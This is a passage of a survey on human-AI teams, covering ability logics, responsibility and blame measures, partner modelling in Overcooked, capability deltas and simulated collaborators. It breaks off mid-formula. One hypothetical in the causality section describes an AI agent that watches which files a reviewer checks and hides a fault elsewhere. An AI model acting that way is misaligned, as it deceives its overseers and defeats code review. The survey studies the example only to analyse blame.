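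Older logics of this kind could express only that a result happens in every possible future or in at least one. The second condition is weak, because a safe release is possible in that sense if the AI might test its work, even when the human cannot make it do so. Alur and colleagues give the example of a processor that needs access to a memory cell. Its designers want to know whether it can get access whatever the other processors do, not only if they all cooperate.

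Ability in ATL is much stricter than capability measured as a success rate. The team that reads 88 of 100 X-rays correctly can't guarantee a correct answer, so in ATL it lacks the ability. ATL also assumes that everyone inside the coalition carries out the plan perfectly and that everyone outside it may do the worst possible thing. An AI agent that usually tests its updates but sometimes forgets fits neither assumption.

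Coalition logic also normally assumes that separate groups can combine any actions available to each. Joint work can violate this assumption. For example, a person and an AI agent may each be able to edit a file, but not at the same moment. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) drops this assumption. It also drops the assumptions that every group always has an available action and that everyone's actions together determine a single outcome.

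### When the human cannot tell which plan works

Now suppose the AI always tests its work and has prepared two versions of the update, one for each format the customers' data may be in. The human chooses which version to publish, and the wrong one corrupts the data.

| | Customers use the old format | Customers use the new format |
|---|---|---|
| Human publishes version 1 | safe release | corrupted data |
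| Human publishes version 2 | corrupted data | safe release |

Under standard ATL, the team can guarantee a safe release by publishing version 1 if the format is old and version 2 if it is new. But a human who doesn't know the format can't follow that strategy.

*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) describes the standard kind of ability as what a group might bring about "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way". In the imperfect-information version of ATL, an agent's strategy must prescribe the same action in any two states the agent can't tell apart. This leaves the human with two simple strategies, always publishing version 1 or always publishing version 2.

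If the customers in fact use the old format, always publishing version 1 would work, but the human has no way of knowing that this is the right plan. Logicians say the team has objective ability in this case, because a winning plan exists. Subjective ability requires a plan that works in every state the agents consider possible, and the team doesn't have one. Jamroga and colleagues concentrate on subjective ability, which is also the better guide to what an approver can be expected to do.

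Information can restore the team's ability without any change to the software or the options. If the AI can see the customers' format and report it, the human can publish the matching version, so the team has a plan that works in both cases. The plan depends on an accurate report, which is assumed in the model because the AI is part of the coalition.

People can also guarantee some results without knowing the hidden fact. In an example from Jamroga and colleagues, a coercer wants a voter to choose a particular candidate but can't see the vote. The coercer can still ensure that the voter either votes as told or is punished, by punishing anyone who doesn't hand over proof of the right vote. An approver who can't judge code could use a similar rule and reject every update that arrives without a proof of safety. If the proofs are reliable and the AI can produce them, the approver and the AI can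 together guarantee a safe release even though the approver never understands the code.

Time pressure is a separate problem. Suppose the human could discover the customers' format by reading records for forty minutes but has only ten. A model that lists "find out the format" as an available action, without counting the time it takes, would wrongly show that the human can choose correctly. Resource-bounded versions of ATL specify the resources each action uses, such as time, and count only strategies that stay within a limit. The team then has the ability with a limit of forty minutes but not with a limit of ten. A realistic model of a rushed approver must represent both limited time and missing information, because the time limit restricts what the person can find out and the missing information restricts what they can do.

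Both repairs make the models harder to check. Alur and colleagues showed that checking time for standard ATL grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. Checking can still be slow, because a system described by 30 yes-or-no facts can have more than a billion states. Adding a budget multiplies the number of states. If the program tracks the minutes left, a ten-minute budget turns each state into 11, and adding a second resource with 20 units would turn it into 231.

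Imperfect information makes the problem harder. In standard ATL, a program can work backwards from the goal and choose the best action in each state separately. When an agent must choose the same action in states it cannot tell apart, the program may have to compare whole plans. An approver who faces 20 distinguishable situations with two options in each has over a million possible plans. Jamroga and colleagues report that, even if the agents remember nothing of the past, the problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. If the agents remember everything, some versions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case.

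Jamroga and colleagues therefore propose tests that need less computation but give only partial answers. One checks whether the team could succeed with perfect information, because if it couldn't, it can't succeed with less. Passing a second test proves that the team has the ability, but failing it leaves the question open.

### How much the outcome depended on each action

Ability concerns what a team could do, but after a failure people also want to know how much each member's action mattered. The obvious test is whether the outcome would have happened without the action, but this gives odd results when several actions would each have been enough. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made a difference by this test, even though the votes together decided the result.

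Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a degree. An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that action. An action that is not a cause of the outcome has degree 0. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has degree 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6.

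Unlike the Shapley values used earlier, these degrees do not divide a joint result into shares. The degrees of the six winning voters in the close election add up to 6. The degree also depends on how the group makes decisions. Suppose ten people at a company approve a faulty update, and any one approval is enough to release it. Nine would have to change their minds before the tenth's decision mattered, so each has degree 1/10. If the company requires all ten approvals, each approver alone could have stopped the release, so each has degree 1.

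Degree of responsibility doesn't account for what agents knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows whose. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10.

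For some purposes the relevant beliefs are those the agent should have had. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that kills him. The doctor may have responsibility 1 for the death but little blame if nobody could have expected the side effect. If any competent doctor would have known about it, ignorance does little to excuse the doctor. This kind of blame is closer than their "degree of responsibility" to what people usually mean when they ask who should answer for an outcome. It is still not a full moral judgment, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives.

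Both numbers depend on what the modeller includes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) acknowledges that there is not necessarily one right causal model. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Both throws are causes if the model records only who threw, but only Suzy's is a cause if it also records whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, a model of a faulty software release might include the AI's submission and the human's approval but omit the manager's decision to allow ten minutes for the review. If a longer review would have caught the fault, adding that decision to the model makes it a cause too.

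### Failing at an assigned task

When a team fails because nobody acted, there may be no harmful action to trace. *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams* (Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues, 2021) instead holds a team accountable if it received a task, had a strategy to complete it, and the task remains undone. The paper uses ATL to check for such a strategy and excludes members whom the team did not need.

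In one example, a vaccination project needs six units of vaccine, and three carriers can deliver five, three and two units. A planner gives the task to the first and second carriers, with the first and third as a backup team, and the vaccine never arrives. Both teams were able to deliver it, so each bears half of the accountability and splits it equally between its members. The first carrier, who belongs to both teams, gets 1/2, and the others get 1/4 each. These shares are Shapley values, but a computer can find them quickly because it needs only a list of the accountable teams.

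The method does not account for what each member actually did. If the first carrier brought five units and the other two stayed at home, the project would still be one unit short and the first carrier would still get a responsibility degree of 1/2. The degrees are therefore better for deciding who must explain a failure than whom to punish.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues also assume perfect information, so overstating what the team can do also overstates its accountability. A human and an AI who publish the wrong version of an update because they do not know the customers' format would be accountable for failing to guess correctly. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest that their calculation could follow an ATL check with imperfect information, which would remove this fault but require more computation.

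Accountability also depends on how the task is worded. If a company tells its approver to ensure that a safe update comes out, the approver can't do this alone and so is not accountable alone. If the company instead tells the approver to ensure that no unsafe update comes out, the approver can do this alone, though the only sure way is to reject every update. The approver is then fully accountable for any unsafe release.

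### Causes in a sequence of decisions

In real teams, people and AI systems respond to each other's earlier actions. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this kind of interaction. In such a process, several agents act step by step, each sees only part of the situation, and chance affects what happens. To work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, the method is to keep the chance events fixed, change the action and rerun the process.

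Changing one action may change what other agents do later, which complicates the usual definitions of a cause. In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote into a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink lacks the antidote. The bodyguard protects the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies.

Under a widely used definition by Halpern and Pearl, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death. If we hold the assassin's action fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink lacked the antidote, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

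Triantafyllou and colleagues change the definition so that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. They also require that no smaller set of changes would have been enough. Under this definition, the assassin's choice is the only cause. The definition also gives sensible results for code review. If an AI agent watches which files a reviewer checks and hides a fault in another file, the reviewer's choice of files is not a cause of the faulty release. If the fault was already there and the reviewer could have found it by opening a different file, the choice is a cause.

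The new formulas also change how responsibility depends on causes. For example, an assassin poisons a drink and would have done so a minute later if the first attempt had not taken place. Under a version of Chockler and Halpern's formula, this assassin has responsibility 1/2, because preventing the death takes two changes. An assassin who would have tried only once has responsibility 1. The new formulas give both assassins 1, because they average over all the causes of the outcome and don't reduce an agent's responsibility for further misdeeds it would have committed. Likewise, an AI agent that submits a faulty update is no less responsible because it would have submitted another after a rejection.

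Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. In a five-round game that ended in a 0–0 draw, they found 19 minimal sets of changes that would have let the agents win. They also corrected the faults they had identified in the older definitions. In the most affected of 250 simulated games, these corrections changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the formula, though the typical change would be smaller.

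The method is hard to apply to human-AI teams mainly because it requires each agent's policy, meaning how the agent would act on any information it might have. In the card game, the researchers wrote the policies themselves. Even exact statistics about a person would not be enough. Suppose an approver accepts 80 per cent of updates that the AI labels safe and 40 per cent of those it labels doubtful. If the AI labels an update safe and the person approves it, the chance that they would have approved the same update with a "doubtful" label could be anything from 25 to 50 per cent, because the two rates don't determine how many of the updates approved under one label would also be approved under the other. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and in their experiments they settled it by choosing one class of causal model.

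### What the AI should have known

The causal accounts so far can be applied to any agents, but Qi, Schölkopf and Jin designed the one in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) specifically for human-AI systems. They object that earlier methods tend to blame whichever agent contributes most, and want to judge an AI by what a responsible system ought to know.

Their main model is a system in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. They compare this system with a human who decides every case. The blameworthiness of introducing the AI is the increase in the probability of error, or zero if there is no increase, multiplied by a discount factor for any savings. If errors rise from 10 to 15 per cent and the discount factor is 0.6, the blameworthiness is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. They leave open how large the discount should be.

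For individual errors, they ask whether the human deciding alone would have made the same mistake. If not, the error is avoidable, and the AI and the designer of the flagging system are responsible. If so, the error is "inevitable", and the human is responsible if the AI flagged the case, while the AI and the designer are responsible if it did not. The AI is responsible for unflagged inevitable errors even though asking for help would have changed nothing, because it should have recognised that help might be useful.

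Qi and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. A simple neural network served as the AI, and a stronger one, ResNet-18, stood in for a human doctor. Letting the weaker network classify the cases it was confident about lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.896 to 0.831.

| Type of error | Errors | Who is responsible |
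|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | AI and designer |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | AI and designer |
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | human |

The AI and the designer are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, although 83 of those would have happened anyway. This gives designers a bad incentive to have the AI flag every image. Responsibility for the 83 errors would then shift to the human, even though those diagnoses would be the same. The 73 avoidable errors would disappear in the simulation, where the doctor is a neural network that doesn't get tired, but a real doctor who had to read every image might start making new ones.

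### One faulty approval

The accounts differ on a common situation. An AI agent writes an update that passes every automatic test but would delete some customers' records. It asks a human for approval, as company rules require. The update looks fine, so the human approves it, and the records are deleted.

| Account | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
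| Yazdanpanah and colleagues, if both had the task of releasing a safe update | ½ | ½ |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues, with equal weight on each cause | ½ | ½ |
| Qi and colleagues, if the human alone would have avoided the fault | none | shared with designer |
| Qi and colleagues, if the human alone would also have made it | all | none |

The last two rows seem the wrong way round. Under Qi and colleagues' definitions, the human is responsible for a flagged error only if they would have made it unaided. A human who gives up a correct judgement because the AI's answer was persuasive bears no responsibility, so the definitions exempt people from responsibility for automation bias. Qi and colleagues hold the AI responsible for avoidable errors because it should have asked for help, but that reason doesn't apply here because it did ask. Their X-ray simulation probably could not expose the problem,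 since the network standing in for the doctor was an image classifier with no tendency to defer to the other network.

The first three rows have a different weakness, because the human's number is the same whether they had ten seconds or a whole day for the review. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame can differ between these cases. Suppose 2 per cent of the AI's plausible-looking updates are faulty, and approving a faulty one always destroys records. With ten seconds, the human could know little more than that rate, so the blame for approving is 0.02. If they had a day and skipped a simple check that would certainly have revealed the fault, they should have known about it, and the blame is 1. Somebody still has to decide, outside the mathematics, which checks a reasonable approver would have made.

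Blame can also be high for someone who contributes nothing. Suppose the AI submits 100 updates, of which 97 are sound and three are faulty, and the human approves them all unread. If the company would otherwise have published every update automatically, there would have been 97 good releases even without the human, so the human's last-member margin is zero. Yet the human had time to check the three faulty updates and could have stopped each of them.

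Conversely, someone in the same company can make an enormous contribution and bear very little blame for the failures. Suppose an engineer wrote a specification, and none of the 97 sound updates would have existed without it. The three faulty updates failed because the engineer copied a wrong value into it from a supplier's manual they had every reason to trust. Copying the value has a degree of responsibility of 1 for each failure. But if such manuals are wrong once in a thousand times, the degree of blame is only about 0.001.

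## Modelling the human member of a multi-agent system

Triantafyllou and colleagues needed a policy for every team member in order to trace the causes of a failure. Designers of AI teammates need one too, because the AI's best action depends on what the person will do next. They usually start from the same framework, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

### The Dec-POMDP

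"Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own actions, and "partially observable" means that an agent may see only part of the situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the agents' actions, however that state arose. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the process by the parts in this table. The table's examples come from the earlier team of a human approver and an AI that writes software updates.

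| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | the agents | the AI and the human approver |
| S | the possible states | whether the update is faulty, tested or released |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | the AI can test or submit; the human can read, approve or reject |
| P(s, a, s′) | the chance that joint action a turns state s into s′ | the chance that approving a faulty update deletes records |
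| Oᵢ | what agent i can observe, and how likely each observation is | test results for the AI, a short summary for the human |
| R(s, a) | the reward that all the agents share | 10 for a safe release, −100 for a faulty one |
| γ | a discount on later rewards, from 0 to 1 | at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 |
| T | the maximum length | the end of the working day |

An agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. Together the two policies determine the team's expected score,

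J(π_AI, π_human) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γᵀR_T],

where R₀ is the reward at the first step and E is an average over everything left to chance. Engineers who build both members look for the pair of policies with the highest J.

### What changes when one member is a person

When a team includes a person, the designer can choose only π_AI and has to maximise the average of J(π_AI, π_human) over the people who might use the system. Wang, Li and colleagues study a general form of this problem, in which the designer controls some of the agents in a team but doesn't know how many others there are or how they behave.

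A convention that works between two programs may be useless in a human-AI team, because nobody can program the human to follow it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that trained together on the cooperative card game Hanabi and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. No human partner would immediately understand this convention.

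Designers can observe a person's behaviour but not the policy behind it. An approver who has accepted fifty sound updates may have checked each one or read none of them.

People differ, and an agent's good average score can hide poor results with some of them. Suppose 80 per cent of people walk clockwise around a shared kitchen. An agent that allows only clockwise traffic scores 100 with them and 20 with everyone else, for an average of 84. A more flexible agent that scores 80 with everyone has a lower average but is much better for one person in five. Testing people without AI does not solve this problem, because Riedl and Weidmann's estimates suggest that ability with AI is partly separate from solo ability.

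A person's policy also changes with experience, including experience of what the AI does, so the AI's choices affect how the person acts later. If the policy were fixed, designers could treat the person as part of the environment and solve an ordinary single-agent problem. Safety rules that assume a pilot will respond to a warning within a certain time use a simple fixed-policy model.

### Assuming an optimal partner

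The simplest way to model the person is to assume that they will make the best possible move. This is safe in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the AI. In a cooperative game, it can lower the team's score. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, one of the AI's moves earns the team 8 points if the human responds well and 1 point if not. Suppose that its other move earns 5 points whatever the human does. The risky move is then better on average only if the human responds well more than 57 per cent of the time (8p + 1 − p > 5), but an AI that assumes an optimal partner always chooses it.

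Training an agent with copies of itself, called self-play, has a similar effect, because the partner always shares the agent's habits. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, measured this effect in a game where four agents must go to four different destinations. There are 24 ways to divide up the destinations, and all of them work if everyone follows the same one. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents trained separately on the same game. Both sets of agents were competent, but they had settled on different conventions.

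### The Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues showed that this problem extends to human partners. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. They used five kitchens, including a cramped room where the cooks easily collide and one where neither cook can make a delivery alone.

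They first recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They trained a model on half of the recordings to predict a person's next action, a method called behaviour cloning, and then trained an agent to work with this model. They trained a second model on the other half and used it to stand in for a new person during testing.

In simulation, self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the human stand-in, as did agents from a small population trained together. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the stand-in than either of these.

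Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of the three kinds of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage over the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01) was statistically significant.

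That result excludes 41 games that were incomplete or in which the person did not seem to be trying, often because they were testing the AI by getting in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), while the advantage over population training remained. The exclusions are reasonable for measuring how well willing partners cooperate, but real users also test the limits of new systems, so the full data may better reflect the first day of use.

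The agents' mistakes help explain the scores. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if traffic moved in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People also learned to work around these habits, which may be why self-play did less badly with real people than with the fixed model that stood in for them. A low score with such a model can therefore exaggerate how badly an agent will do with people who adapt to it.

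### Imitating recorded people

Behaviour cloning assumes that people will act as the recorded people did in similar situations, so it has trouble with situations the recordings don't cover. Carroll and colleagues' models sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. The models were also poor in two of the five kitchens, where training with them helped less.

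Even a fairly accurate model of the human can make an AI fail if the AI relies on it completely. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that chose its actions by predicting the human's. It did well when its model exactly matched the stand-in for the human, but when it used the other cloned model, it got stuck in loops and earned few or no points.

Recordings of people working together may also be a poor guide to how they work with an AI. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved over successive rounds of Overcooked as they developed a shared strategy. People with an AI partner tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the AI, with no visible effect on the team's score. A model trained only on human pairs could miss this change of role. Measuring contribution by counting deliveries would also give the person more credit, even though the team's score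 had not visibly changed.

### Training with many kinds of partner

Designers can avoid having to model people accurately by training an agent with so many different partners that a new person is likely to resemble one of them. A common method is to train several self-play agents from different random starting points and keep early, less skilled versions of each. The final agent then learns to work with all of them.

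Training an agent with a collection of partners assumes that the collection includes what people will actually do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a failure with a person who prefers to cook tomato soup. Training with partners of varying skill had not prepared the agent for this preference, so it added onions, which made the soup worthless. The Dec-POMDP's shared reward can hide this problem because it assumes that everyone in the team wants the same thing.

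Varying the training partners more deliberately can help. Kang and colleagues penalised partners for entering certain places, which forced them to find other ways to finish the task. On the four-destination game, an agent trained with these partners scored 982 with copies of itself and 957 with agents trained separately by the same method.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen and reports that people follow several conventions. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions beat 3.25, the average score people achieved with an expert human partner, and the evidence for that advantage is modest (p = 0.045).

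### Identifying the partner during play

An agent can also try to work out what kind of partner it has while they work together. Researchers call cooperation with unfamiliar partners ad hoc teamwork. Suppose an agent thinks a new partner is equally likely to prefer clockwise or anticlockwise traffic. Partners who prefer clockwise traffic turn left at a junction 80 per cent of the time, and those who prefer anticlockwise traffic do so 30 per cent of the time. After one left turn, the probability that the partner prefers clockwise traffic is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73 per cent. After three left turns, it is 95 per cent.

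This calculation depends on having the right types on the list. If the person turned left only to avoid the agent, the agent would become confident about a preference that the person doesn't have. The agent is also slow to notice when the person changes their mind. After those three left turns, the person would have to turn right three times before the agent considered "anticlockwise" more likely.

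*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) adapts to partners without using a fixed list of types. The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on records of 36 partners with different hidden preferences and of agents that had learned to work well with each. In a new team, CooT chooses its actions using its last five games with the partner, without further training. When the researchers suddenly replaced one simulated partner with another, CooT took one to six games to recover. It performed worse when given more than five games of history, probably because the older games no longer matched the partner's current behaviour.

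An agent that makes poor inferences about its partner can do worse than one that makes none. In the same tests, PACE, which tries to match each partner to one from its training, averaged 36 points across five kitchens. HSP, which trained with partners that had varied preferences but did not try to identify them, averaged 56.

### Modelling what the person believes

Some models include the person's habits and their beliefs about the AI. An approver who thinks the AI is almost always right may skim its updates, and an AI that could predict this might point out the part that most needs checking. This approach assumes people act sensibly on their beliefs and that the AI can infer those beliefs from their actions.

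Different beliefs can lead to the same action. An approver may skim because they trust the AI or because they have a meeting in two minutes, and a warning might change the trusting approver's behaviour but not the hurried one's. Beliefs also change. Kelly and colleagues found that people quickly revised their estimates of an AI after seeing its scores. The person may also be thinking about what the AI expects them to do, which can make the model endless, so designers have to decide how many levels of this reasoning to include.

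### Recent results with human partners

Wang, Chuang and colleagues tested CooT with 36 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Each person played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. The table compares the average scores from these rounds with those from simulated partners in the same kitchen.

| Agent | Training | With simulated partners | With people |
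|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | copies agents that adapted well to their partners | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| MEP | many partners, chosen for varied behaviour | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| HSP | many partners, with different preferences | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| CooT | learns to adapt from recent games | 38.3 | 63.5 |

CooT scored highest with people, and half of them chose it as the best partner. It beat MEP by about half a soup per round, but their reported score ranges overlap. Behaviour cloning was clearly worst with simulated partners but scored about ten points more than HSP with people. A designer who tested these agents only in simulation could have chosen HSP, the worst of the four with people.

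In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a stronger test that uses new kitchens as well as new partners. They count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and say that almost all neglect new environments. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that agents trained across many kitchens might learn conventions closer to people's. Jha and colleagues later found that training across many kitchens helped even with self-play.

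Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained a group of self-play agents on many computer-generated kitchens, then trained another agent, CECP, to work with them in many kitchens. CECP also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's actions.

Seventy-three people played a short game with each of six agents in random order, using two standard kitchens. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, while four of its rivals had trained specifically for them. It still scored significantly higher than all five rivals, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. This is good evidence that an agent can cooperate with strangers in an unfamiliar kitchen, although the kitchens followed the rules it had trained on.

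The scores don't show which recent method is best, because Zhang and colleagues did not test CooT. Short games leave little time for adaptation, so *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gave people four-minute games of 2,400 steps, compared with 400 or 600 steps in many earlier studies. Standard Overcooked also shows both players the whole kitchen, which removes one of the main difficulties in a Dec-POMDP. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) restores it with a burrito-making game in which players see only part of the kitchen.

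### Capability Deltas

Mandischer, Usai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas*, compare what the members of a team can do with what the task requires, whereas models of a person's policy predict what that person will do. They start from IMBA, a German method for matching people, particularly people with disabilities, to suitable work. IMBA rates a person's abilities, such as lifting and reaching, and a job's requirements on the same scale from 0 to 5.

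For each ability j, the capability delta is

δⱼ = rⱼ − fⱼ(human's rating, machine's rating),

where rⱼ is the requirement and fⱼ is a rule for combining the two ratings. A positive delta is a gap that the team still has to fill, and a negative one is spare capacity. The deltas for all the abilities form a vector. These ratings describe how much a member can do and not how reliably, so they differ from capability as a success rate.

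In this invented example, a person and a robot have to fit a heavy part into a machine.

| | Lifting | Reaching | Finger dexterity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task requirement | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Human | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robot | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Delta for the human alone | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Delta if all ratings add | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Delta if only lifting adds | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The person alone needs 2 more points of lifting and 1 more of reaching. If the members' ratings added up, the team could do the job with capacity to spare. Lifting can add up, because two members can push the same object upwards. But if neither can reach the part alone, having both try does not help. Mandischer and colleagues say that most abilities are like reaching, so the team's limit is the rating of its better member.

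Even for lifting, adding the scores assumes that both members push in the same direction and that each point on the scale represents the same amount of force. If keeping the part level takes 1 point of their combined effort, the team's lifting score falls from 5 to 4, which is just enough.

Now suppose the person leans forward to reach the part. This closes the gap in reaching but lowers the person's lifting from 2 to 1. The team can then lift only 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, so it has a new gap in lifting. Each problem has a solution on its own, but the solutions don't work together.

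Interactions between abilities can also help a person complete a task. *Conjugated Capabilities* (Mandischer, Füller and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone with limited arm movement may be able to reach an object by bending their torso. A robot that considered only the arm's delta would take over a task the person could still do. The study found an average correlation of 0.52 between abilities in 476 rehabilitation patients' ratings. This fits the paper's argument, but a correlation alone does not show that one ability can replace another. The paper acknowledges that a single illness or a rater's habits could also produce correlations.

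A person may not want a gap filled. In a trial of Capability Deltas, a paraplegic man assembled parts with a robot arm. The robot improved his posture by bringing a part within easy reach, but he disliked this because the task then demanded too little of him. He welcomed its help with positioning screws, which he had found almost impossible alone. This was one person in a staged demonstration, so it shows only that a smaller gap is not always better for the person.

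Ability ratings also leave out the time members spend waiting for each other. In *Abstract Models of Human-AI Teams*, Langley and MacLellan represent members as tokens moving through a network of tasks, with a time and a chance of success for each step. In one of their games, three players search separately and must all finish before the team can continue. If each is equally likely to take 10 or 20 minutes, the average time is 15 minutes for a player but 18.75 for the team, because it waits for the slowest. Such models can compare team designs quickly, but their predictions depend on the times and success rates they are given.

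### Teams with simulated people

Language models can also play the human members of a team, which lets researchers run many more sessions than they could with people. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* used language models this way in teams that analysed archaeological data. Each team had an AI agent and up to two simulated people, one instructed to focus on data analysis and the other on interpreting the research question. One language model, DeepSeek V3.2, played every member.

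The researchers compared ordinary shared workspaces with three ways of organising the work. In the first, the team began by recording who knew what and what evidence the answer needed. In the second, certain actions required approval from a member assigned in advance. The third, the full version, combined the shared record with approvals that the team itself assigned. Including a baseline of one agent working alone, there were 13 conditions. The researchers ran 38 tasks three times in each condition.

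Another language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The AI alone averaged 0.71, and the teams' averages were as follows.

| Simulated people | No added structure | Shared record | Assigned approvals | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Without added structure, the team with both simulated people did worst. Useful suggestions were often missing from the final answer. In one session, a collaborator asked for broader evidence, but the agent continued with its own method and gave an unsupported date. The full version raised the three-member team's score by 0.13. It also increased the number of messages from about 6 to 18 per session, a burden that the score does not include.

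The evidence that the best team beat the AI alone is weak, because the team led by 0.05 and each average has a standard error of about 0.05. The AI alone scored highest on another measure, how well the evidence in each session supported the answer, with 0.28 against 0.23 for the best-scoring team.

The simulated people also had no expertise that the AI lacked, because they ran on the same model, though their instructions directed their attention to different parts of the problem. A real archaeologist might know something about a site that is missing from both the data and the model, so these results could understate what an expert adds. They could also overstate the value of approvals, since a real approver might be tired, busy or inclined to trust the AI.

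### How far simulated people resemble real ones

The main evidence for using simulated collaborators in place of people comes from earlier work on the same software by Shao and colleagues. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* cites their finding that simulated collaborators reproduced key patterns in real participants' behaviour. This supports using simulations to look for likely problems, but a simulation can reproduce common patterns and still be wrong about which team design works best.

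There are several reasons to expect such errors. The shared-workspace researchers warn that their simulated people may vary too little in strategy and in how readily they take initiative. They also cite work in which scientists' preferences about an AI's next action were highly individual and easier to predict from their past interactions. A short description such as "data analyst" contains none of that history. Instructions can also greatly change the outcome, as Kim and colleagues found when they encouraged simulated users to be vague.

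The Overcooked results give a more direct reason for caution, although the simulated partners there were game-playing programs, not language models. The agents ranked in a different order with simulated partners than with people, which matters more to a designer than whether every score is too high or too low.

The shared-workspace study suggests only that adding a knowledgeable person to a real team may not help if nobody is responsible for using what they know, and that a shared record combined with approvals is worth testing as a remedy. Research on human groups has long found similar losses from poor coordination, which makes this more plausible than the simulation alone would, but the simulated gain of 0.13 does not predict how much human teams would improve.

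Researchers could test the stand-ins by giving real analysts some of the same tasks, with and without the added structure. If the designs ranked in the same order in the simulation as they did with the analysts, designers could use the simulation to decide which new ideas to try first. They would need to repeat the check for other kinds of work and whenever they changed the language model.

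## Testing the machine alone or testing the team

Most popular tests of AI models have no human participants, real or simulated. In a machine-alone test, the model gets a task, produces an answer and receives a score. A team test scores people and AI working together.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argued that machine-learning researchers should use team tests much more. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) made a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. The argument has three premises: tests influence what developers build, machine-alone tests miss abilities and risks that arise in use, and researchers can measure team performance at an acceptable cost.

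The project page for the first proposal, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, defines a team test by who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how the organisers score the result. It writes the team's performance with model i as

Y = fᵢ(K, L),

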